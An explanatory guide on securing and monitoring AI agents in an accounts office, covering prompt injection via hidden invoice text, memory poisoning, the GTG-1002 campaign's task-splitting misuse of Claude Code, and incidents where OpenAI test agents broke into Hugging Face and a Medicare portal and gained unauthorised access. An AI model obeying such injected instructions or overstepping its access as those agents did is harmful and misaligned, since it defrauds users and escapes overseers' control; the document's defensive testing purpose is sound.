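### How 99% can become zero

Suppose a tester plants 1,000 varied errors and a check catches 990 of them. All ten misses are invoices that show the bank account only in a rubber stamp. If stamps are as rare among real errors, the check will catch 99% of those too. But a fraudster who learns about the stamps will use one every time, and the check will catch none of those invoices. The 99% is an average over the tester's mix of errors, so it doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the errors.

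A fraudster who doesn't know the weak spot can search for it. If each new attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the check, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 300 attempts it is 95%.

That calculation assumes the office ignores the failed attempts. If somebody investigates the first flag and blocks the sender, the fraudster has only a 1% chance of getting anything through first. But the flags help only if staff can pick them out from the about 49 false alarms that a 5% rate produces each day. A fraudster who can buy the same software can also practise on a private copy, where the office can't see the failed attempts.

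One attack can also defeat safeguards that would normally fail separately. Hidden text in an invoice also reaches the office's second reviewer if that reviewer is a model that reads the original invoice, but not if the reviewer is a clerk who phones the supplier on the number already on file.

### Four routes for an attacker

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content an agent reads, such as the white text in the fraudster's invoice. Memory poisoning means putting a false entry into the notes an agent keeps between sessions. An attacker may also take over a tool or supplier the office relies on, or be an authorised user who misuses the system.

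| Route | What a defender can observe | What limits the damage | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text in a file that doesn't show on the page; a tool call the task didn't need | No access to payments for any agent that reads outside documents | Whether instructions in a test document change any action |
| Memory poisoning | An entry that came from an outside document; a deleted claim that returns | A rule that such entries can't authorise anything | Behaviour in later sessions as well as the first |
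| Compromised tool or supplier | An unexpected new version; answers that disagree with a second source | Separate, narrow credentials for each tool; a quick way to disconnect it | A stand-in tool that returns plausible false answers |
| Misuse by an authorised user | A pattern of requests over hours or days | Limits on each person's total; a second approver for irreversible acts | A series of requests that are each allowed |

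Some measures limit damage even when an attack fools the model. One is least privilege, giving each component only the access its job requires. Another is keeping untrusted content away from any component with authority. For example, the harness could accept only a supplier number, an order number and an amount from the read step, so that no sentence from an invoice reaches the pay step. The read step might still return a false amount, so large payments would also need a person's approval.

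A compromised supplier is the hardest of these to observe. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of an attacker who alters a vendor's software before the vendor distributes it. It recommends monitoring outside services for departures from expected behaviour. But every ordinary update from a model vendor also changes the model's behaviour, so a departure alone doesn't indicate an attack. The office can rerun its planted faults after each update, and it can time how long staff take to disconnect a tool and cancel its credentials.

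### Testing against prompt injection

Many published tests use a fixed list of attacks, but an adaptive attacker watches how the defended system responds and revises the attack. Defences tested only on fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. For example, *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Zhan and colleagues got past all eight defences they tried, with success rates above 50%.

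*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares tests that use fixed attacks with tests that use adaptive ones. The best-scoring defences let few fixed attacks through in 420 cases. When an attacking program could see the result of each attempt and revise its attack, success rates reached up to 50%. That figure comes from a subset of 40 vulnerable cases, so it shows that the defences can fail badly but not how often they would fail across the full set.

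A good score against fixed attacks may have little to do with the defence. In tests with *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked effective. The generated attacks regained some success against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed one. Many of those defences also reduced how much ordinary work the agents completed, so tests need to measure that too.

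A failed attack can be equally misleading. *RAISED* (2026) tested a defence against fixed attacks and also against an adaptive attacking program. The program received no signal about which attempts were better, so it could not improve them, and the paper does not count its failure as evidence of robustness. The office's testers should first confirm that their attack works with the defences switched off.

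*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against an attacking agent that tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds, making more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter that used ordinary code to check each response before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

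A different attacker might still find a way around the code, and a known secret is unusually easy to filter. But the rule that the pay step takes account numbers only from the supplier file is almost as exact as a filter for a known secret, if code enforces the rule.

### Testing against memory poisoning

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026) describes an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but if an agent saves the claim as a preference, it might leak every later invoice too, long after the email has left its context.

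The researchers planted one such instruction in a tool result, then had an agent continue with ordinary tasks in new sessions. They tested five memory systems and had another model tune the instruction's wording to each. With the tuned wording, the agent did what the attacker wanted during the first session in 4% to 26% of runs, depending on the memory system, and in at least one later session in 30% to 71% of runs. Later sessions offer more opportunities, which explains some of the difference, but a test that ended after the first session would have missed many successful attacks.

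The results also depended on what the memory already held. Letta, one of the five systems, had later failures in 51% of runs when its memory started empty. In another test, with more varied tasks and about 50 ordinary conversations already in memory, Letta had no later failures, while a system called Memora still had them in 45% of runs. The office should therefore test with a copy of its agents' real notes.

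Yang and colleagues did not test any defences. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 defences on 1,227 cases and ten models. An attacker might put a false claim in one memory entry, split it among several entries that look harmless alone, or write an entry that has no effect until a certain occasion, such as the month-end report. The table shows how often the false memory produced the answer the attacker wanted.

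| Defence | Single entry | Split entries | Delayed entry | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% | 63% |
| Favouring entries from reliable sources | 44% | 17% | 72% | 52% |
| Consistency check before saving | 5% | 23% | 28% | 20% |
| A model judging each entry before saving | 12% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Source weighting, consistency check and anomaly filter together | 4% | 12% | 14% | 11% |

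The consistency check stopped most single entries but was less effective against split or delayed entries, because these may look fine when the agent saves them. Split entries work only if the agent retrieves all the pieces together. When it did so despite checks before saving, the pieces changed the answer about 84% of the time.

The attacker chooses the type of entry, so the worst figure in a row is a better guide to the risk than the average. Even the worst figure may be too low, because the 1,227 cases were not adapted to get past each defence. Using a more capable model did not prevent corrupted answers. Without defences, GPT-5 had the highest rate of corrupted answers, at 67%, and GPT-4o the lowest, at 55%.

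Filters also need careful tuning. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), which tested agents that handle health records, reports that a badly chosen trust threshold can cause a filter to reject every entry or miss subtle attacks. Saving less to memory would reduce the risk, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that saving and retrieving freely also helps agents with long tasks. It adds that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning, so memory needs separate tests.

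*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) proposes limiting what a memory entry can do based on its source. Attackers can disguise the source by getting the agent to summarise a hostile document in its own words, getting a trusted tool to repeat the claim, or planting several entries that seem to confirm one another. Existing defences failed against up to 68% of these attacks. The proposed design, which permanently ties each entry's authority to its original source, stopped all of them on eight models, but its designers also built the benchmark.

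Under this rule, the office could use a note based on a supplier's document to find an order but never to authorise a change of bank details, however many agents had repeated the note. The rule would not help if the attacker controlled a source that the office had labelled as trusted.

### Misuse by an authorised user: GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The group succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic called it GTG-1002 and attributed it with high confidence to the Chinese state. The group's operators told the model that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests, and they divided the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

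Anthropic estimates that the model did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators had to check its results for silent errors, because it sometimes reported obtaining credentials that didn't work.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, and says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The cybersecurity training organisation SANS reports that detection came less than two weeks after the first confirmed offensive activity. Anthropic then spent ten days determining the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began work on earlier detection.

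Outsiders questioned much of this account. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports complaints that Anthropic had published no evidence for its attribution and no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations could look for in their own systems. A BleepingComputer article in the AI Incident Database adds that Anthropic did not answer the publication's requests for technical information. Experts in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* questioned how autonomous the operation was. Anthropic also corrected its summary, which had described thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was a total of thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second.

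The attribution and the 80–90% figure therefore depend largely on Anthropic's own account. The doubts about autonomy matter less to the office, because an attacker can divide a forbidden job into permitted pieces just as well by hand. A bigger gap is that the report gives no detection rate, so readers can't tell how many similar campaigns went unnoticed.

In the office, an employee could split a £30,000 payment to a friend's company into four payments of £7,500, each below the £10,000 limit. To catch this, the harness has to add up payments by employee and by supplier over days or weeks. The office can test this by having an authorised member of staff try the same split in the test copy and recording how many payments go through before anyone notices. It would also be easy to add an alarm for accounts that act faster than a person can, although an attacker who knew about it could slow down.

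### Recovering from an intrusion

After an ordinary error, the office can usually trust its other records, but after an intrusion it has to assume that the attacker may also have altered the supplier file, the agents' notes and the logs. Nelson and colleagues say that working out how far the damage extends is often among the hardest parts of the response. They recommend checking other likely targets as well as the known ones, because a superficial search can leave the attacker active elsewhere.

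If a fraudster has changed Harlow Print's bank details, the office should confirm every change of bank details made since the attacker could first have gained access. It should also search all the agents' notes, because deleting the original entry can leave later copies of a planted instruction in place. In the tuned attacks by Yang and colleagues, 37% to 63% of the retrievals that contained the planted instruction included versions saved or rewritten in later sessions.

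The office also has to preserve evidence before it cleans anything up. Nelson and colleagues advise protecting the incident data and a record of what the investigators did. For an agent, the data would include its memory, transcripts, tool results, prompts and model version, along with the document that carried the attack. The copies should be stored where neither the agents nor anyone using their credentials can reach them.

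Investigators sometimes let an attacker continue for a while to learn more. The NIST guidance warns that this can be dangerous because the attacker may gain further access. An office that sends money every few minutes has little reason to take that risk and should stop payments first.

The next job is to replace credentials, including staff passwords and the keys that agents use to call tools, since an injected instruction may have led an agent to reveal them. If the office replaces them while the attacker still has access, the attacker can steal the new ones.

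Nelson and colleagues recommend restoring from clean backups and checking the backups for signs of compromise first. The latest backup often contains the same false data as the live system. Suppose a false entry arrived on 3 March and the office found it on 20 April. Every nightly backup from 3 March onwards contains the entry, so the office must restore the copy from 2 March and re-enter seven weeks of genuine changes from the original documents. If the attacker had access before 3 March, even that copy may be unsafe. An office that keeps backups for only 30 days would have no clean copy.

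The guidance also calls for fixing the root cause before putting a restored system back into use. Otherwise the read step would follow the same hidden text the next time it arrived. The office can check the fix by running the original attack on a restored test copy, then looking for the false entry in new sessions, as it did with the planted statement about order numbers.

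## Finding hidden errors in a running system

In the backup example, the office had to re-enter seven weeks of work because nobody found the false entry between 3 March and 20 April. Tests before launch can't rule out such delays, so the office has to keep looking for errors while the system runs.

### Why monitors can miss what users notice

A monitor can report a system as healthy while its users get bad service. Cloud engineers call this gray failure, which Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) define in *Gray Failure* as a state in which at least one user of a system, either a person or another program, observes a problem that the system's own monitor does not.

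One example comes from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, where faults such as a driver bug left some customers' virtual machines with severe network problems. The monitor relied on heartbeats, regular messages that indicate a machine is running. Another program on the same physical computer forwarded these messages, so they kept arriving even when the virtual machine could barely reach the network. Azure did nothing until a customer reported the problem.

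The accounts office could easily build a monitor with the same flaw. Its dashboard might show that all four steps are running, that 1,000 invoices went through today and that none is waiting. All of that would still be true if every payment meant for Harlow Print went to Harlow Paint.

Gray failures can also spread from one server to others. In an Azure storage incident, a reporting bug hid a capacity shortage on one server. The storage manager kept sending the server data until it crashed, then restarted it and sent more. After several crashes, the manager took the server out of service, which put more load on the others, and they began to fail in the same way. Azure's computing service had recorded a rise in storage errors before the storage service detected anything, early enough for someone to act.

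Spare components don't necessarily help, because the system switches to a spare only when it detects a failure. Suppose a request goes to 20 servers, each time through one of four network switches chosen at random. The chance that it uses a particular switch at least once is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%. If that switch occasionally drops packets and the monitor doesn't detect the fault, the switch can delay nearly every request. Adding switches makes it more likely that at least one has such a fault.

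In a 2017 paper, Huang and colleagues recommend measuring several signs of health instead of one heartbeat, sending test requests that imitate what users do, and combining observations from many parts of the system. Huang later presented Panorama, a system that can turn any component into an observer. The 2017 paper draws on its authors' experience at Azure and gives no incident counts, so its claim that gray failure causes most cloud incidents is an informed opinion.

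The office's users include its suppliers. The office could ask the 20 largest for a monthly statement of what they are owed and compare each statement with its own ledger. A statement from Harlow Print would show the missing £1,840 without waiting for a phone call. The office could also send a known invoice through the live system every hour, with the payment blocked, and compare the output with the known correct result.

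### Twenty-two hidden failures in one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records such failures in unusual detail. Wu runs a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs, which gather information, write digests and send them over messaging apps. By the end of the study, the system had 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 checks that its parts followed written rules.

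The study covers 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026. To be included, a failure had to reach the live system, stay hidden for a time while every automatic indicator was green, and end in a full written investigation. Wu grouped the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The live computer behaved differently from the development one | 1 | A text tool stopped at an invalid character and disabled the monitoring script for seven days |
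| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A function looked for a file in three wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| A program discarded the error or its cause | 5 | An alert reported "502: Bad Gateway" but left out the cause, an exhausted usage quota |
| The system turned the error into plausible text | 4 | A digest announced a software release that never happened |
| Someone missed a step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

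The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, an agent saved "task complete" notes in a file that happened to have a reserved name. Whenever that file contained text, the system instructed the model to answer with a short acknowledgement if nothing needed attention. Another component removed such acknowledgements before delivery, so the user got no replies, although every component was working as designed.

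In the 60-day case, backups to an external drive kept failing. Wu ruled out six explanations before finding that the operating system was denying scheduled jobs access to the disk. It had also been denying the diagnostic tools access, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. The failures that stayed hidden longest tended to be in the connections between simple parts, where no test ran.

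Wu estimates, without giving counts, that about 70% of the failures were found when a person read the system's output and noticed something odd, such as a missing report or a shallow digest. This share can't fairly be compared with the tests' share of almost zero, because a failure that a test caught would never have entered the study. But it does suggest that reading the output is worth scheduled time. Wu set aside 30 minutes a week for it and kept finding more problems than the automatic checks did. A daily review by a language model also found real problems, though the reviewer had bugs of its own and once reported a complete text as cut off.

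### What the audits caught

Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the rule checks already in place could have caught them. No check could have fully caught an incident, though two might have given partial warning. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. Wu judged that the checks added afterwards would block at least half of failures of the same kind in 13 of the 15 cases (87%).

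The 87% is a judgement about what the new checks would do, not a measurement of how many actual recurrences they stopped. The zero is also less surprising given that the study includes only failures during which the automatic indicators stayed green. Still, the conclusion that audits are better at stopping repeats than at predicting new failures makes sense, because someone has to think of a problem before writing a check for it.

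Fixing one instance of a mistake often wasn't enough. Two days after Wu repaired a program that lacked a line it needed to load other code, an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight more programs. Wu reports that no mistake recurred if an automatic scan checked all the code for it, but the study was too short to show how long that will last.

All these figures come from one system with one user. Wu and Claude, the AI model that helped build the system and draft the paper, classified the incidents, and nobody independent repeated the classification. Wu may read output more closely than most people, which would inflate the 70% figure. The study also leaves out any errors still hidden when it ended, so the true range may extend well beyond 60 days.

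### Errors retold as plausible text

Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for a system that turns an internal error into fluent, false output. In one case, a nightly job used a language model to pick out themes from about 290 notes and then combine those themes. A malformed character cut one request short, and the server returned an error. Log messages went into the same channel as results, so the program saved "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a theme. The model then wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the system sent it out as a routine digest. (Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets.) The most important repair was to send log messages to a separate channel.

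In an ordinary gray failure, the user knows that something is wrong. Here the user, too, gets a false sign of health, so checking the output is a less reliable safeguard. Wu considers this class specific to systems with language models, but one of the four incidents did not depend on a model inventing anything. When a model call failed, an ordinary backup program sent leftover headings as a weekly review and recorded that the model had written it.

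The office could get a similar result if its order lookup failed and the harness passed the error message to the approve agent as ordinary text. The agent might respond to "400: bad record" by writing that Harlow Print's paperwork is incomplete and asking the supplier to send it again. A clerk would probably believe this and not suspect that the lookup had failed. To prevent this, the harness should keep error messages separate from results and stop the invoice when a lookup fails.

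Alerts also need to be kept out of the model's chat history. Wu's system saved an alert there, and 36 minutes later the model answered an unrelated question by telling the user to change a disk-access setting. Wu now removes alerts from the history and labels where inserted text came from. Wu also added prompts that forbid the model from making things up, and certain suspect kinds of claim became 53–92% less common in one job. Those figures measure how the model wrote and don't show whether its claims were true.

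### Breaking a monitor on purpose

The program that ran Wu's rule checks looked for each check's code in a field with a particular name. For 67 of the checks, the code was in a field with another name, so the program ran an empty string instead. An empty string can't produce an error, so all 67 checks passed for months. Wu discovered the problem only when he tested a new check by breaking the rule it was supposed to enforce, and the check passed anyway.

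Wu uses the term "sabotage validation" for a test in which the tester creates the problem that a monitor is meant to catch, confirms that the alarm goes off, and then undoes the damage. Wu also staged 16 kinds of damage to the system's code, ten copied from past incidents and six aimed at suspected gaps. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu added some that the first run had shown were missing.

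In the office, a tester could put the wrong supplier name on a marked invoice that the pay step cannot pay. The test succeeds only if an alert reaches the person who is supposed to act on it. The tester should then try to disable the check by stopping it, removing its access to the supplier file, or giving it an empty list of invoices, each of which should also raise an alarm. Reporting how many invoices each check examined helps distinguish "no problems in 1,000 invoices" from "no problems in 0 invoices".

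The alarm also needs a route that still works when the monitored system fails. In one of Wu's incidents, the component that carried messages was down for nine hours. A quiet-hours filter blocked the alerts, including those on the emergency channel. Another monitor wrote a warning to a log but alerted nobody, and a restart program reported success without checking that the component was working. (Nine hours is shorter than the stated minimum of 13, so Wu's range is approximate.) The office could send alerts by text message through a separate provider, and have a small program on another computer raise an alarm if the main monitor stops reporting.

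### Three incidents and who noticed them

Three incidents at larger organisations show how far apart the error, its discovery and its disclosure can be.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first, and when | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse answers from Claude | From 5 August 2025 | Users, in early August | 9 September, with a full account on 17 September |
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, in the week of 13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
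| Access to an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, by 12 August | 24 September |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. One, introduced on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. Two more followed on 25 and 26 August. A routine change on 29 August greatly increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Users had been complaining since early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and fixed or reversed most of the changes between 2 and 12 September. In its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanks users for detailed reports that helped to isolate the bugs.

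Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test can also miss a rare fault by chance. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going wrong, a test of 100 requests has a 45% chance of containing no errors, and a single bad answer would be hard to notice. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change. It has since promised to run quality tests continuously on the live systems. The office could mark every model update and settings change on the same chart as its supplier complaints.

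In the second incident, the victim found the problem before the organisation responsible did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company's infrastructure and that the company did not know which model was involved. Hugging Face's monitoring used language models to separate real security signals from routine ones. The company later changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

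The attackers were agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face the next day. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI made the connection after it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its models were the source.

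OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the hacking evaluation, but they advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, another alert led them to a serious compromise of an internal service. They repaired the service, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders handling the July alert were unaware of the message board and its significance. Monitors had raised the June and July alerts, so more monitors alone would not have solved the problem without someone to connect those alerts with the May observation.

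The Medicare incident stayed hidden the longest. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents released to Australia's parliament. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs. It emailed the agency on 10 September, using an address for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours.

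OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the incident and another 29 to report it. The agency learned of it 84 days after it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems missed the access. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems much sooner, perhaps partly because that attack involved more than 17,000 recorded events.

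### How often to audit

Suppose two faulty invoices get past the office's checks every day. A perfect audit every 90 days would find 180 of them each time. Between audits, the number of undetected faulty invoices would rise steadily from zero to 180, averaging 90. A weekly audit would cut the maximum to 14 and the average to seven.

If λ is the rate of undetected errors and T is the time between audits, the average number present is

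λT ÷ 2

If a system is audited every T days, an error stays hidden for T/2 days on average, which is 45 days with a quarterly audit and 3.5 days with a weekly one. Multiplying this time by the error rate, here two new errors a day, gives the average number of hidden errors. Engineers use the same formula for plant protection systems that are tested only at intervals, but there it gives a probability instead of a number of errors.

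Real audits miss some errors. If each audit has an independent chance d of finding any given error, and T is the time between audits, an error stays hidden for T × (1/d − 1/2) on average. At d = 50%, a weekly audit leaves errors in place for an average of ten and a half days, with an average of 21 present at a time. Errors that the audit can never find are a more serious problem. If one faulty invoice in ten has such an error, 73 will build up in a year however often the office runs the audit.

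Weekly audits require no more reading than quarterly ones if a clerk reads each invoice once. But one clerk can't read all 1,000 invoices a day, so the office will probably need to check a sample.

Suppose a system processes 1,000 invoices a day, two of them faulty, and a clerk checks 50 chosen at random. Each faulty invoice has a 5% chance of being in the sample, so the clerk finds one about every ten days on average. By then, about 20 faulty invoices have gone through. There is also a 5% chance that the clerk finds nothing for 30 days, which might tempt a manager to end the checks. The first faulty invoice found should prompt a search for similar errors, because the sample misses about 19 out of every 20.

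The same sample is much more likely to reveal a sudden change. If a model update makes 5% of invoices wrong, the clerk has about a 93% chance of finding at least one error that day.

The office can also focus its checks on the invoices most likely to be wrong. Suppose 100 invoices a day involve new bank details or similar supplier names, and these contain one of the two daily errors. If the clerk reads 40 of them and a random ten of the other 900, the average wait for the first error falls from ten days to about two and a half. The random ten are still necessary because an unexpected kind of error may not be among the 100.

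### What to record

Wu argues that a report on a hidden failure should state how long the failure stayed hidden and who noticed it. The office should also record which available signal nobody read. These answers help it decide what to fix. If suppliers find most of the errors, the office needs to check more of what suppliers experience. If the evidence was already in a log, the office needs to get it to someone who can act, which also depends on whether staff report what they see.

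To measure how long errors stay hidden, it helps to record when each error occurred, when the first sign of it appeared, when someone able to act learned of it, and when the affected person was told. The median and longest delays are more informative than the average, which one very old error can distort. A thorough audit may raise these figures at first because it uncovers old errors, so a rise doesn't prove that detection has got worse.

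The entry for the Harlow payment might record that the error was hidden for 45 days and that Harlow Print's accountant noticed it. The approve step had recorded the £60 difference between the invoice and the order as within tolerance, but this signal went unread.

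## Stopping, undoing and repairing the damage

How much an organisation has to repair depends on how fast errors arrive and how long they continue:

exposure = error rate × (time to detect + time to stop)

Suppose two payments a day go to the wrong supplier, a clerk finds out after 30 days, and the office takes another day to stop them. That leaves 62 payments to repair, worth £114,080 at £1,840 each. Stopping instantly would have prevented only two, so for a slow error almost all the benefit comes from finding it sooner. For a fast error, the time to stop matters too. If a model update causes errors in 50 invoices a day and the daily sample reveals the problem after a day, taking another day to stop doubles the number of wrong invoices to 100. Stopping within an hour would keep it to about 56.

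The office should then stop new errors, find everything affected, restore it or compensate for the damage, verify the result, and restart, in that order. Skipping ahead can repeat the error. If the office pays Harlow Print before correcting the supplier record, the second £1,840 will also go to Harlow Paint.

### Stopping and falling back

Payments should stop first, because the office can't reverse them by itself. The harness can stop them by withdrawing the pay step's access to the bank, which is more dependable than telling an agent to stop. The read step has to stop as well, because it may still be writing wrong names into records that other agents use.

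Somebody still has to pay the urgent invoices. A clerk who spends six minutes on each invoice can process 80 by hand in an eight-hour day, so replacing the whole system would take 13 clerks. If only 50 invoices a day are urgent, one clerk is enough. But after five days 4,750 other invoices will be waiting, and there will be pressure to clear them by restarting at full speed. The office should decide beforehand which invoices can wait, and make sure somebody can still do the job without the software.

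A system can also fall back automatically. In 1975 Brian Randell described the recovery block, in which a program saves its state, runs its main version and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the program returns to the saved state and tries an alternative version. In the office, the test could check whether the office issued the invoice's order number to the named supplier. If it didn't, the harness discards the record and looks up the supplier by tax number. If that also fails, a clerk reads the invoice.

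A recovery block works only if the test catches the error and the alternative doesn't make the same mistake, so a second copy of the same model is a poor alternative.

### Finding everything the error touched

In 31 days the office processed 31,000 invoices, and rereading them at a minute each would take more than 500 hours. If the harness saved the document, the model version and the supplier record behind each decision, these records of origin let a clerk narrow the search to invoices the faulty version processed for suppliers with similar names. Checking 600 such invoices would take ten hours.

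The clerk then works forward from each wrong record to everything that used it, including the order, the approval, the payment, the agents' notes and any reports. Some of these will still be correct. The month's total spending is the same whichever Harlow got the money, but the spending per supplier is wrong.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing every fact with its source version, the time it was observed and a list of the conclusions that depend on it, so that correcting the fact also flags those conclusions. REVISE, one of the systems the paper reviews, uses recorded dependencies to redo only the work that a correction affects.

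*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that a system can undo an action later only if it saved the necessary details, such as a payment reference, when it acted. The office therefore has to start keeping these records before anything goes wrong. The survey found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back.

Records of origin also cover only what happens inside the system. A buyer who read that spending on Harlow Paint was over budget may have cancelled an order, and the office will learn of it only by asking. The office should therefore replace the file and send a correction to everyone who received a wrong report.

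### Restoring, compensating and holding back

| Method | Use in the office | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and rollback | Return the supplier file to an earlier copy | The copy is clean and covers everything that changed |
| Recovery block | Try a second way of identifying the supplier | The test catches the error, and the second way doesn't repeat it |
| Saga | Ask for the money back, withdraw the approval, reopen the order | Every action has an offsetting one, and it works |
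| Staging | Hold payments in a queue until they pass a check | The action can wait, and the check can find the error |
| Fallback | Have a clerk pay the urgent invoices | Somebody still has the skill and the time |

A saga, introduced in a 1987 database paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem, divides a long job into steps and pairs each with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM uses a language model to generate these actions when it sets up a job. Another system, STRATUS, keeps a stack of executed actions that an undo agent can reverse, and uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse each batch.

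A model could write the wrong compensating action, and even the right one can fail. For example, Harlow Paint might refuse to return the money, and then a person has to take over. Even with a full refund, Harlow Print still waited weeks for its payment.

Staging avoids this problem for any action that can be delayed. Wang and colleagues describe Cordon, which holds outgoing actions in an outbox and checks them together before releasing them, and Planarian, which records a compensating action for each change to a remote system. They compare eight recent systems and studies of this kind and conclude that none removes the need to settle what outside services have already done.

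*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes that every tool should declare how to reverse its action, who may do so, what it costs and how long reversal remains possible. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool declare that it is destructive but provides no direct way to state any of those four facts. The office could add them to its list of delegated decisions. For example, if the bank accepts recall requests only until five o'clock, the checks on that day's payments need to finish before then.

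### When the confirmation never arrives

Before undoing or repeating an action, the office has to know whether it happened. Suppose the pay agent sends Harlow Print £1,840, the bank moves the money, and the connection drops before the bank's reply arrives. The agent sees only a timeout, and if it tries again, it will pay Harlow Print twice.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) recreated this situation in 12 simulated business tasks, such as sending a wire transfer. Each trial ran twice, once without a fault and once with the confirmation missing. Agents succeeded in 84% of the fault-free runs. Of the trials that succeeded without the fault, only 47% also succeeded when the confirmation was missing. Agents that simply retried duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

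The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a reference that lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Adding keys reduced duplicates only to 45%, because three of the 12 services checked them. On those three, there were no duplicates, and the agents completed every task that they could complete without a fault. Keeping a log on the agent's side barely helped (52%), because the agent couldn't tell from the log whether the service had carried out the request.

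The timing of the failure also mattered. Failures before the service had changed anything caused no duplicates among the tasks the agents could do. When a failure interrupted a change with several parts, retries, keys and logs all worked badly.

The main test used two small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, but Wang and colleagues cite another benchmark, LIMBO, in which frontier models duplicated a pending or redelivered change in 56–74% of episodes. Attaching a key to every change lowered the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The office should therefore ask its bank whether it checks keys. If the bank doesn't, the harness needs to check the bank's ledger for the payment before any retry.

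### Why a restarted agent may not repeat itself

When an ordinary program restarts from a saved state, it usually sends the same request as before. An agent writes its request again, so the wording or details may differ. In Kraishan's tests, runs of the same task often ended differently even without faults. The model or the documents may also have changed since the first request.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can stop an idempotency key from preventing duplicate actions. In a payment, for example, the restored agent may invent a new reference number, so the bank treats the repeated request as a new payment. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, restored an agent to a point just before an action it had already completed. It repeated the action in all ten trials, while agents that were never restored did so in none of ten. The researchers also surveyed 12 agent frameworks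 and found none that guaranteed a tool's action would happen exactly once.

One proposed design keeps a record of irreversible actions outside the agent. After a restore, a repeated request would get the saved reply, and a different request would have to wait until someone explicitly approved a new branch of work. The design had not been built, and it relies on a language model to decide whether two requests mean the same thing. For payments, the office can use a simpler rule: the harness derives the key from the supplier's tax number and the invoice number, without input from the agent.

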